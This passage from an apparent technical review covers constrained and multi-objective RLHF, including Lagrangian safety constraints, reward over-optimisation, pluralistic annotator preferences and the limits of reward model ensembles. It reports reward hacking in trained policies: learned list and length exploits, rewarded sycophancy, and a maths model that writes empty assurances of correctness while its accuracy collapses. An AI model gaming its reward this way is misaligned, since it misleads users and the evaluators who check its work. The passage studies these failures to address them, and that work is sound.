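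### The best policy for a fixed multiplier

While λ stays fixed, the policy's task is ordinary reward training with r − λc in place of r. The exact formula for the best policy becomes:

π_λ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp((r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why no other policy does better, we can rewrite what training maximises for a prompt x:

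average of (r − λc) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_λ)

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that disappears only when π equals π_λ.

In one example, a prompt has two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy. The harmful response has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the harmless one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. The average cost must be at most 0, and β is 1.

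| λ | r − λc, harmful | r − λc, harmless | Chance of harmful response | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 1.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 62% | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.27 | −0.46 |

Without a constraint, λ is 0 and the policy gives the harmful response 73% of the time. Raising λ to 0.5 makes the adjusted scores equal, which lowers the rate of harmful responses to 50% and the average cost to exactly 0. A higher λ would also meet the limit but would reduce reward unnecessarily.

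A developer who knew that 0.5 was the right weight could have fixed it at that value and obtained the same policy. So Safe RLHF's advantage over seven fixed weights doesn't show that constraints can produce policies that fixed weights can't. More likely, the best weight lay between the values the team tried, or changing the weight during training helped the network learn.

The threshold still has an advantage over a fixed weight, because it keeps the same limit on harm when the reward scale changes. If the developer switches to a reward model whose scores are twice as large, the two responses score 4 and 2. With the weight fixed at 0.5, the probability of the harmful response returns to 73%. With the threshold fixed at 0, λ rises to 1 and the probability stays at 50%.

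Some limits are impossible to meet. In this example, the average cost reaches −1 only if the policy never gives the harmful response, and no finite λ achieves that. If the multiplier keeps rising, the developer may therefore have set too strict a limit.

### Why training can go in circles

Each update to the policy depends on the current multiplier λ, and vice versa, so both can overshoot. While the policy breaks the limit, λ rises. By the time the policy is back within the limit, λ may be higher than necessary, so the policy keeps getting more cautious. λ then falls until the penalty for harm is too small, and the policy breaks the limit again.

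Li, Ju and Shroff show the effect in a simple two-player game. One player chooses x to make the product xy large, and the other chooses y to make it small. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take gradient steps of size 0.1 simultaneously, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √1.01, so after 100 steps they are about 64% further away. Their average position over many rounds can still approach the solution if the steps are small enough. Most of the theory for such methods concerns that average, but developers normally ship the final model from training.

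The KL penalty damps the policy's side of this motion, but not always enough. In another example from Li, Ju and Shroff, one prompt has two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint allows the first response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy already gives it exactly that often, so the reference policy is the best policy. With β = 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the policy kept oscillating around this optimum under ordinary updates.

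### What the optimistic method proves

Li, Ju and Shroff's remedy is an optimistic primal-dual method, which updates both the policy (primal) and the multipliers (dual). Each round begins with a trial step that predicts the next policy and multipliers. The real step starts from the same point, but updates the policy using the predicted multipliers and the multipliers using the predicted policy.

For language models, the team used a simpler version that changes only the multiplier's update, replacing the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}. If the average cost was 1 over the limit in the last step and is 0.6 over now, the ordinary update uses 0.6, while the optimistic one uses 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. The multiplier therefore grows more slowly as the policy approaches the limit.

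The theorem assumes that:

- rewards are bounded;
- some policy meets every constraint with room to spare;
- the reference policy gives every response at least some minimum probability.

If the policy can take any form and the updates are exact, the final policy and multipliers converge to the optimum. After t rounds, a combined measure of their distance from the optimum is at most a constant times ρ^t, where ρ is below 1.

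With a neural network, the final policy is guaranteed only to end up near the optimum. The bound on its distance from the optimum depends on the errors in each update and on the smallest probability that the policy gives any response. That probability is tiny for long texts, so the bound may be too loose to be useful in practice. The final policy could also slightly exceed the limit.

In the experiments, the optimistic version met the safety constraint with competitive rewards, and ordinary training ended up less safe. But Li, Ju and Shroff deliberately chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. Their step size for the multiplier was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The result is good evidence that the optimistic version works with large steps, but weaker evidence that it beats carefully tuned ordinary training.

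### Finding the multiplier before training

Another way to avoid circling is to find the right multiplier first. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, substitute the formula for π_λ back into the training objective. For a single cost limit, this leaves a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β · average over prompts of log( average over reference responses of e^((r − λ(c − τ))/β) )

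The best multiplier is the λ ≥ 0 that minimises D. In the two-response example, D is 1.62 at λ = 0, 1.50 at λ = 0.5 and 1.62 again at λ = 1. D has a single minimum, so a computer can find it quickly.

The calculation needs only responses from the reference policy and their scores. Huang, Li and colleagues drew 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, found λ, and then trained the policy once on the combined score. They report in a poster that the estimate of λ stabilised quickly.

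Their constraints require the trained policy to be safer than the reference policy by a chosen margin. As in Satija and colleagues' comparison with a baseline, per-prompt constants cancel, so the margin is still meaningful when the safety model is trained only on comparisons. But a policy can beat a harmful reference policy by the margin and still be unsafe.

A second version of the method needs no separate reward or safety model. It trains one policy on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety comparisons. It then scores a response by how much more likely each policy is to produce it than the reference policy is.

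For eight margins between −1.4 and 5.4, the safety gains the team predicted before training were close to those it measured afterwards with the same safety model, and the policies nearly met their constraints. This is encouraging because the method relies on a formula that a real network can only approximate. In *Alignment of Large Language Models with Constrained Learning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) object that such methods don't reach the optimum for actual language models, and that methods that update policy and multiplier together often fail to converge. They return to repeated updates, but train the policy almost to completion for each new multiplier. Li, Ju and Shroff say this can require a lot of computation.

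### Applying the multiplier without training

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (July 2026), finds λ in much the same way but leaves the model unchanged. Its simplest use is best-of-n sampling with r − λc as the score.

The paper proves that the average cost under π_λ never rises as λ increases. It falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost, averaged over prompts and divided by β. LARA can therefore find λ by binary search, raising λ if the average cost is too high and reducing it if the cost is lower than necessary.

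Another theorem bounds the error in λ from limited sampling, but the bound is very loose. Even if all scores lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search covers λ from 0 to 1, the theorem applies only with more than nine million responses per prompt. The case for using small samples therefore depends on experiments.

The theory also describes a policy that samples responses with the probabilities in π_λ, whereas best-of-n always picks the response with the top score. In the two-response example, best-of-2 gives the harmful response 75% of the time if λ is just below 0.5, and 25% if it is just above. Across many prompts, these jumps happen at different values of λ, so the average cost changes more smoothly. In tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, the calculated λ did fall at the boundary, as smaller values broke the limit and larger ones reduced helpfulness to gain more safety than the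 limit required.

LARA can also guide the model word by word, but this is only a heuristic, because an exact method would have to average over every way the response might continue. With the Llama model, all the word-by-word methods scored lower on helpfulness than the unguided model when learned reward and cost models did the scoring.

Safe RLHF still achieved the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, so avoiding training means accepting a worse one. It is also uncertain how much LARA's penalty helps. In best-of-n, λ had a clear effect when the learned models scored the responses, but almost none when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The paper suggests that GPT-4o-mini confuses helpfulness with harmlessness, because its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. That is plausible, but the learned models came from the Safe RLHF project and may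 respond to differences that matter little to readers. Human ratings could settle which explanation is right.

### Capping each reward model's score

Constraints can also address errors in the reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how real quality changes as training pushes up a single reward model's score. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, studied the same problem with two reward functions. They define a proxy point for each function, the score beyond which real quality falls, and train a policy to reach both points without going past them. Stopping training early can't do this reliably, because the functions reach their proxy points at different times.

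Their policy was GPT-2, an early language model, trained to write the next line of an everyday conversation. One reward measured how closely the line matched the wording of the real reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. To find a proxy point, they trained on one reward alone, without a KL penalty, and noted that reward's score when a separate measure of quality peaked.

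These peaks, found by training on one reward at a time, are the wrong caps when a policy trains on both. Suppose real quality is highest when the two scores add up to 6, perhaps because both rewards favour detail and too much detail hurts quality. Suppose also that training on either reward alone raises the other score half as much. Quality then peaks when the trained score is 4 and the other is 2. Capping both scores at 4 would allow a total of 8, well above the best total, while capping both at 3 would limit the total to 6.

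Moskovitz and colleagues therefore fitted a surface that predicted quality from both scores, and set the caps at its highest point. These caps worked better than caps set at the two separate peaks. Raising or lowering them by 10% made the results worse.

The most successful version trains the policy to hit both proxy points exactly while staying as close as possible to the reference policy. Its multipliers can become negative, so training lowers a score that overshoots. It did better than ordinary PPO with tuned weights and was more stable when training ran three times as long. A more obvious version, which maximised the weighted rewards under upper limits, did worse. In one run its multipliers and scores swung widely, as expected from the circling problem.

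All these methods need some measure of real quality to find the caps. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation by adjusting the caps during a single run, but they still had to check quality during that run. As a stand-in for real quality, they used an average of six automatic text measures, which they chose because it fell when training pushed either reward too far. The experiment therefore shows that caps can work when over-optimisation occurs, but not how well the caps would track human judgement.

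Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, criticise caps for keeping policies near the initial model even where the reward model is still reliable. They sorted responses by whether the reward model's training data made every token possible at its position. The reward model agreed with a stronger "gold" model on 75.9% of the response pairs that passed this test, but on only 58.1% of those that failed, which is not much better than chance. If reliability depends this much on the kind of response, a cap on the average score can stop a policy from scoring higher with good, familiar answers, yet let it reach the cap with strange ones.

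Another alternative is to reduce the benefit of high scores. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the raw score with the probability that a response beats a reference response. A response that leads the reference by 2 points receives 0.88, and one that leads by 4 receives 0.98, so the policy gains little from extreme scores. This method does not require locating a proxy point. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes both reshaped rewards and early stopping among current remedies.

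### Moving the threshold to get a set

A developer who trains under constraints can still produce several policies to choose from. Each row of the two-response table gives the best policy for a different limit on average cost, from 0.46 down to −0.46. Huang, Li and colleagues trained one policy for each of eight margins, and the policies became safer and less helpful as λ rose. They could reuse the same scored responses to find λ for every margin, but each policy needed its own training run.

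A single run gives some information about other cost limits, because the multiplier λ is the rate at which the training objective improves as the limit is raised. At λ = 0.5, a small increase in the limit improves the objective by about half that amount. In the two-response example, moving the limit from 0 to 0.1 raises the reward, after the KL penalty, by about 0.045. A developer who sees a high λ knows that a slightly looser limit would raise the reward a lot, and can decide whether to consider it.

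Setting different minimum rewards can produce different compromises between conflicting reward models, while changing the cost limit doesn't settle the conflict. In the four-policy example, maximising reward model 1 while requiring at least 4 from reward model 2 gave C. With the same cost limit and no random mixing, requiring at least 2 gives A and requiring at least 6 gives D, so these three runs recover the whole safe Pareto set.

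The two approaches can therefore end with the same policies, and LP3 treats the Lagrangian method as a special case of its own search. But training a separate policy for each combination of requirements soon takes too many runs. Ten settings for the cost limit and ten for each of two minimum rewards make 1,000 combinations, so a developer who wants a broad set of policies would do better to train one network that takes the requirements as an input.

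## Do the reward models measure the same human preference?

Merging the reward models is appropriate only if they estimate the same preference, and computing a Pareto set is appropriate only if they represent several.

In the earlier example, the three safe policies score (9, 2) for A, (5, 5) for C and (2, 9) for D. Suppose both models estimate the same preference, and careful human judges would rate A and D at 3 and C at 5. Choosing the policy whose lower score is highest gives C, which is correct. People offered all three may choose A or D because one model scores it at 9, and they would end up with a policy that the judges rate 2 points lower than C.

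Now suppose that model 1 correctly measures what experts want from an answer and model 2 correctly measures what beginners want. Taking the lower score still picks C, so everybody gets a 5. A menu based on the same scores would let experts choose A and beginners choose D, so everybody would get a 9.

### Models of a single quality

Some reward models are meant to measure only one aspect of preference. Williams (2024), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback*, trained a separate model for each of about a dozen principles, including toxicity, factuality, detail, conciseness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). GPT-3.5-Turbo compared pairs of answers on one principle at a time, and each model learned from the comparisons for its principle.

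A high score from the toxicity model means only that an answer is low in toxicity. A curt refusal could score high even if people would not prefer it. Similarly, a long answer may score high on detail and low on conciseness without either model being wrong. A rule that subtracts points for disagreement would still penalise that answer.

Williams combined the scores using the weights that best predicted people's overall choices in a set of human comparisons. The sycophancy model, which gives higher scores to less sycophantic answers, was the only one to get a negative weight, so the answers people chose tended to be more sycophantic than the ones they rejected. A single model trained on those choices could have learned to reward flattery without anyone noticing. With separate models, a developer can change the sycophancy weight without collecting new feedback, although the total then predicts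 the recorded choices slightly less well. Shapira, Xiong and Singh point out in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models* that people find it easier to compare answers on one objective than overall. Asking about one quality at a time may therefore also produce better data.

One of Williams's results suggests that the distinction doesn't always matter in practice. Weighted sums, the minimum, the median and several other rules all did better than a single model, but Williams could not detect any difference among these rules. If treating separate qualities as rival estimates did much harm here, the minimum should have done worse. The rules may have performed similarly because feedback on some principles was strongly correlated, so most rules would rank most answers the same way.

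### Models that blend people who differ

Even a single model of overall preference may not match any actual person's preferences, because it already combines the judgements of different annotators. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator is. They prove that when hidden context is present, standard Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by the average share of comparisons it wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, a model that can represent any scores, and pairs drawn uniformly at random.

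Suppose 60% of annotators like long answers best, then medium ones, then short ones. The other 40% like medium answers best, then short ones, then long ones.

| Answer | Wins against long | Wins against medium | Wins against short | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks the medium answer first, although 60% of annotators prefer the long one. If the developers had collected no short answers, the model would have ranked the long answer first. Two reward models trained on the same people's preferences can therefore disagree because their data contained different alternatives, and more data of the same kind would not remove the disagreement.

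Small changes in how often each alternative is sampled can change how responses are ranked. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups of users and three responses. Raising the third response's share of the sampled alternatives from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. The paper also applies the Borda count to a survey in which 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car. The option that came first was only the second or third choice of each political group, and a modest change in how often each alternative appeared put a different option first.

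The ranking also leaves out how strongly people prefer one answer to another. In the example above, the first group might value long, medium and short answers at 9, 1 and 0, and the second at 0, 2 and 1. The long answer has an average value of 5.4 and the medium one 1.4. But if the first group's values are 2, 1 and 0, and the second's are 0, 9 and 1, the averages are 1.2 and 4.2. If people always choose what they value more, both cases produce the same comparisons, so no method could recover the average value from them.

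Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the danger with a college-advice chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so training removes the information. The poorer students lose much more from this than the majority gains. Weighting preferences by their strength would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could give too much influence to people with extreme preferences.

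Blending does this damage when annotators differ systematically, but not when they share a preference and make random mistakes. If hidden context adds only independent noise, with the same distribution for every response, the learned ranking generally matches the ranking by average value.

### Scores with a spread

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each response a range of possible scores. In one version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each response, and training fits both to the comparisons:

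P(a preferred to b) = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If response a's mean is 2 higher and both standard deviations are 1, response a wins 92% of the time. If σ_a is 3 instead, it wins only 74% of the time. The spread measured by these standard deviations can remain however much data developers collect, whereas the spread within an ensemble comes largely from limited data and chance in training.

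The team tested the method on a dataset in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The model had no labels showing which criterion applied. The share of variation in scores that came from the responses themselves, rather than from hidden context, was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined, so the method did detect the mixture.

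Another test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get harmful answers out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25% of these prompts. Another version of the method, which judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its range of possible scores, did so for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. A model trained only on the harmlessness data preferred the harmful answer for under 4% of the prompts, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance. The range is most useful when nobody recorded which standard each annotator applied. Developers who know the standard can train two models and combine them deliberately.

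However, a wide range can come from two groups with different values or from individuals who keep changing their minds, so the range alone doesn't show which.

### Keeping the annotators apart

If developers know who gave each label, they can avoid blending different people's preferences. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) treats the preferences of different groups as separate objectives and looks for Pareto-optimal policies. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) takes a similar approach with simulated robots. It trains one reward model for each teacher, then a set of policies that weight the teachers differently.

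In the main tests, two simulated teachers had conflicting goals, such as speed and low energy use. Across four tasks, policies made almost no progress when trained on a single reward model of the teachers' pooled comparisons or on the average of two separate models. LEMUR came closest to the results of training on the teachers' true rewards.

The comparison favours sets of policies, because Adikari and colleagues counted the best of six policies for each teacher, while the pooled and averaged methods had only one policy each. Against another method that also returned six policies, LEMUR had a clearly larger hypervolume on one of four tasks. In a small human test, team members acted as the teachers and each made 200 comparisons in under half an hour. One wanted a robot to run fast and the other wanted calm movement, and LEMUR learned a policy that balanced the two. Because the teachers conflicted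 by design, these experiments show how merging can hurt performance when preferences differ, but not how a developer could find out whether they differ.

### When the safe Pareto set contains the best policy

Once developers decide that the models measure different things, they still need a reason to trust the safe Pareto set. It contains the best safe policy under the following condition. Suppose a policy's true value depends only on its average scores,

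U(π) = f(V₁(π), …, V_m(π))

and f rises whenever one score rises and no other falls. Let π\* be the safe policy with the highest true value. If another safe policy dominated π\*, it would score at least as high on every model and higher on at least one, so its true value would be higher too. That contradicts the choice of π\*, so no safe policy dominates it, and π\* is in the safe Pareto set.

The proof works for any f that rises with every score, where f is the value a person gives to a policy's scores. People who weigh the scores differently can therefore all find their best safe policy in the same set.

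The condition can fail even when the models cover everything people care about, because f applies to averages. For instance, the coin toss between A and D dominates C on average, but someone who wants every answer to be balanced would still prefer C.

A more serious failure occurs when the models leave out something people value. We can add a policy F to the example, with scores of (4, 4) and a cost of 1, and suppose people also care about truthfulness, which neither model measures. The cost limit of 2 applies to every policy, so it still excludes B.

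| Policy | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Truthfulness (unmeasured) | True total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| D | 2 | 9 | 2 | 13 |
| F | 4 | 4 | 9 | 17 |

F is the best safe policy by 4 points, but C dominates it on the two measured scores, so F is not in the safe Pareto set. Merging the scores doesn't help, since C beats F on both the mean and the minimum. Maximising reward model 1 while requiring at least 4 from reward model 2 again selects C. The two models agree about C and F, so the developer can't detect the problem from their scores. Adding a third model that measured truthfulness correctly would put F in the set, but somebody would first have to notice that truthfulness is missing from the scores.

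When each reward model represents one person, the policies found by optimising for all of them can leave out the best policy for someone else. Adikari and colleagues describe a robot with three underlying rewards, for speed, jump height and energy use, and two teachers who weigh these differently. The resulting set of policies covers compromises between the two teachers, but it may not include the best policy for a third person who cares mostly about jump height.

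Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, tested whether true value rises with a reward that leaves something out. They built rewards from simple features, trained language models on them, and checked every 500 steps whether the score from a strong "gold" reward model was rising too. When they rewarded length alone, the gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps, then fell steadily as the answers kept getting longer. Penalising repetition as well made the fall smaller. When they also rewarded relevance to the question, the gold score rose reliably, but rewarding relevance alone failed much as rewarding length alone had.

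These experiments used a learned model in place of human judges, so they show which features reproduce that model's scores. They also cover only the policies reached during training. A steady rise across those policies is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the condition holds for every policy in a set.

### Evidence that could tell the cases apart

The most direct way to separate lasting conflict from random error is to ask the same person twice. In the earlier case where 60% of annotators choose one answer, two annotators picked at random disagree 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4). That rate is the same whether each annotator has a 60% chance of choosing that answer or 60% of them always choose it and the rest always choose the other. But when asked again, annotators contradict themselves 48% of the time if each answer is an independent 60% chance, and never if their preferences are fixed.

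Real annotators seem to show both patterns. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators on similarity of meaning was low, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But when annotators rated the same pairs again, 19 of 24 ratings matched exactly and the other five moved by one point. That suggests lasting differences between people, although 24 repeats is a small sample and the annotators rated similarity, not preference.

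Annotators' judgements were much less stable in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. When annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts that differed only in wording, 16.7% of their paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. These errors don't simply cancel out, because the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

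According to the same paper, repeat labels can't distinguish a conflict of values from an ambiguous question. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both will give stable answers, so their disagreement will look like a conflict of values. Clearer instructions might remove the disagreement, and offering people two policies would be the wrong response.

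Many datasets don't record who gave which label, and this limits what anyone can learn from them. Halpern and colleagues note that infinitely many mixtures of people can produce the same vote shares. Shirali and colleagues show that an approximate correction towards the average reward is possible if each label is paired with just one other from the same person. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) proves that a limited number of two-way choices per person can't identify the underlying preferences, even with infinitely many people, but that rankings of three or more responses can.

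Sorting labels by group can show whether a disagreement follows group lines. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), specially trained annotators and a second group compared the same 209 pairs of answers, and could call a pair equal. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on only 4.5%. In the remaining quarter or so, one group saw a difference and the other did not. Many of the questions concerned general knowledge, logic or mathematics, so differences in skill or care are a likelier explanation than conflicting values. If everyone had been required to pick a better answer, some of those ties would have looked like conflicts. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether a split vote reflects lasting differences, forced choices or both.

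Annotators could also report a conflict directly. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, let them call two options incomparable, meaning that each is better in some respect. Their model of these labels uses the differences δ between the two options on each of d objectives. The probability of each label is proportional to:

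- e^(sum of δ / 2) for preferring the first option, and e^(−sum of δ / 2) for preferring the second;
- e^α for calling them equal;
- e^(γ · √d · (standard deviation of δ) + β) for calling them incomparable.

The constants α, β and γ describe the annotator's habits. With α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.5, the model gives a 78% chance of "incomparable" if the first option is 4 points better on one objective and 4 points worse on another. If the options instead match on both objectives, "equal" is the most likely label, at 48%. A forced choice would produce an even split in both cases, so the extra labels preserve information that ordinary comparisons lose.

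Drago and colleagues prove that, with two objectives and enough varied data, the labels identify both objectives, except for which is which and how strongly they conflict. Any policy that maximises a positively weighted sum of the learned objectives is then Pareto optimal for the true ones, though such policies may cover only part of the Pareto front. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the labels equally well. The results assume that the number of objectives is known and that annotators choose "incomparable" only when objectives conflict, but annotators may also choose it when a question confuses them. The team illustrates the theory only in a small grid world.

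All of these labels concern individual responses or short stretches of behaviour, but developers have to choose between policies. They could therefore show people answers from A, C and D to new prompts, without naming the policies, and ask the same people again later. If nearly everyone prefers C, the high scores of A and D are probably reward model errors, and merging is reasonable. If some people reliably choose A and others D, merging would take away something they want.

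Such a test should also include a few policies from outside the safe Pareto set. If people prefer F to C when both reward models score C higher, the set may not contain the best policy. The models may omit something people care about, or both may measure their intended qualities badly. To help find out which, people could also compare the same answers on truthfulness and on each quality the models are meant to cover.

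## Does disagreement reveal where reward models are wrong?

If people's comparisons show that several reward models estimate the same preference, merging them is reasonable. But cautious merging lowers a score only where the models disagree, so it helps only if errors show up as disagreement. In the earlier example, the minimum rule lowered response P's score because one of the five models gave it a 1. If all five had given it a 6, the mean, the minimum and the variance rule would have returned 6.

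### Pretraining ensembles and fine-tuning ensembles

Eisenstein and colleagues used their sets of 25 reward models to test whether more varied models are better at catching each other's errors. Each set came from five pretraining runs of T5, a Google language model, with five separate fine-tuning runs for each. Each pretraining run used a different random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of training text.

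They built ensembles of five from these reward models. Each member of a pretraining ensemble comes from a different pretraining run, while the members of a fine-tuning ensemble share one pretraining run and differ only in their fine-tuning seed.

In one test, the 3-billion-parameter reward models ranked 64 summaries of an online post, and a larger reward model compared the top-ranked summary with an ordinary one from the same policy. The top-ranked summary won 90.0% of the time with a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% with a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% with a single model.

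The kind of ensemble mattered more when the team trained policies with PPO. Using 770-million-parameter reward models, they reduced the KL penalty weight from 0.03 to 0.01, which let the policy move further from its starting point. With a pretraining ensemble, the larger model's score for the policy rose from 1.85 to 2.04. The score fell from 1.66 to 1.56 with a fine-tuning ensemble, and from 1.51 to 1.43 with a single model. With the smallest reward models, it fell in all three cases.

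The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it may share their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model not trained on that data, to repeat some of the comparisons. Ensembles still beat single models, but PaLM 2's judgements showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's scores.

### Exploits that every model rewarded

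Even with pretraining ensembles, the trained policies picked up habits that are easy to recognise:

- In helpful dialogue, about half of the policy's answers contained lists. In the preference data the share was about 8%, for preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of online posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the original.
- Policies trained to write factually accurate news summaries wrote short, vague ones with fewer numbers.

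Policies trained on individual ensemble members developed the same habits, so disagreement between the members' scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data. For example, the summaries people preferred were slightly longer than the ones they rejected. Five models can all learn to favour longer summaries and extend that preference to lengths no annotator judged. All the models can also learn the same bias from the labels. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives the example of an authoritative tone that reliably won annotators' approval.

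These experiments are three years old and used small models, but the problem has persisted. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) compared ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their seeds with a single model made by averaging the weights of eight specialised sub-networks. The single model generally kept a higher "gold" score during PPO, although that score still declined after its peak. The gold model was trained on the same preference data, so this test would miss any error that came from the data.

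Rentschler and Roberts (2026) used more varied evaluators in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics and based its reward on how likely an evaluator was to answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. With one evaluator, accuracy rose above 90%. When training continued much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the policy had learned to write empty assurances that its answer must be right.

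The team then averaged the log-probabilities from four evaluators of different families, which is a cautious rule. If three evaluators give "Yes" a 90% probability and the fourth gives it 1%, the combined reward corresponds to a probability of 29%, compared with 68% for a plain average. Accuracy still collapsed, because the policy found wording that most of the evaluators rated highly.

### Shared error and model-specific error

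Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why caution can fail in this way. In the simplest version of their analysis, once the models are on a common scale and per-prompt constants are gone, model j's score for a response is

scoreⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the response's true quality, c is the error that all J models share, and uⱼ is the error specific to model j. The errors average zero over the policy's responses and are independent of one another. Averaging the J models shrinks the specific errors but leaves c as it was:

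error variance of the mean = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

Disagreement is the average squared distance between the models' scores and their mean. Since q and c appear in every score, they cancel:

expected disagreement = (1 − 1/J) · Var(u)

Disagreement therefore measures only the part of the error that averaging already reduces.

The same formulas can use σ², the total error variance of each model, and ρ, the correlation between two models' errors:

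error variance of the mean = σ² · (1/J + (1 − 1/J) · ρ)

expected disagreement = σ² · (1 − 1/J) · (1 − ρ)

These two quantities always add up to σ². The mean of J correlated models is also as accurate as the mean of J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent ones, which is the ensemble's effective size. For five models with σ² = 1:

| Correlation between errors | Error variance of the mean | Expected disagreement | Effective size |
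|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

As the correlation rises from 0 to 0.6, the error variance more than triples while disagreement falls by 60%. A rule that subtracts points for disagreement would therefore subtract fewer points as the mean became less reliable.

A developer cannot measure σ² directly because it depends on true quality, which nobody observes. If the developer knew that σ² was 1, they could subtract the disagreement of 0.32 to get the mean's error variance, 0.68. Without σ², they can infer from a disagreement of 0.32 among five models only that Var(u) is 0.4. The mean's error variance is then 0.08 if the models share no error, and 4.08 if Var(c) is 4.

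### Why scores alone cannot reveal the shared part

Afrin and Shihab prove that no other calculation on the scores would do better. Suppose five models give a list-style answer the scores 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and all give a plain answer a 4. The true qualities may be 6 and 4. Or both answers may deserve a 5, and the models may share a bias that adds 1 point to lists and takes 1 point from plain prose.

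The general proof works in the same way:

1. Start with any explanation of the scores, in which each score is true quality plus error.
2. Choose an amount h for each response, which can differ between responses but averages zero.
3. Add h to the response's true quality and subtract h from every model's error.
4. Each score is still the same sum, so every average, minimum, variance and correlation of the scores is unchanged, although the shared error is different.

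Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, so choosing between them requires either outside evidence about quality or an assumption about how errors arise. Scoring more responses with the same models wouldn't be enough to tell which is correct.

### How search makes shared error worse

Picking the response with the highest score favours responses that the ensemble overrates. Let v be the error variance of the ensemble's mean score, and suppose large errors are no more common than under a bell curve with that variance. Afrin and Shihab bound the average overestimate for the best-scoring of K candidates as follows:

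1. The overestimate for the chosen response is at most the largest of the K errors.
2. For any s > 0, e^(s · largest error) is at most the sum of e^(s · error) over all the candidates, and this sum is at most K · e^(s²v/2) on average.
3. Taking logarithms, the largest error is at most (log K)/s + sv/2 on average.
4. Setting s to √(2 · log K / v) makes this as small as possible, which gives the bound √(2v · log K).

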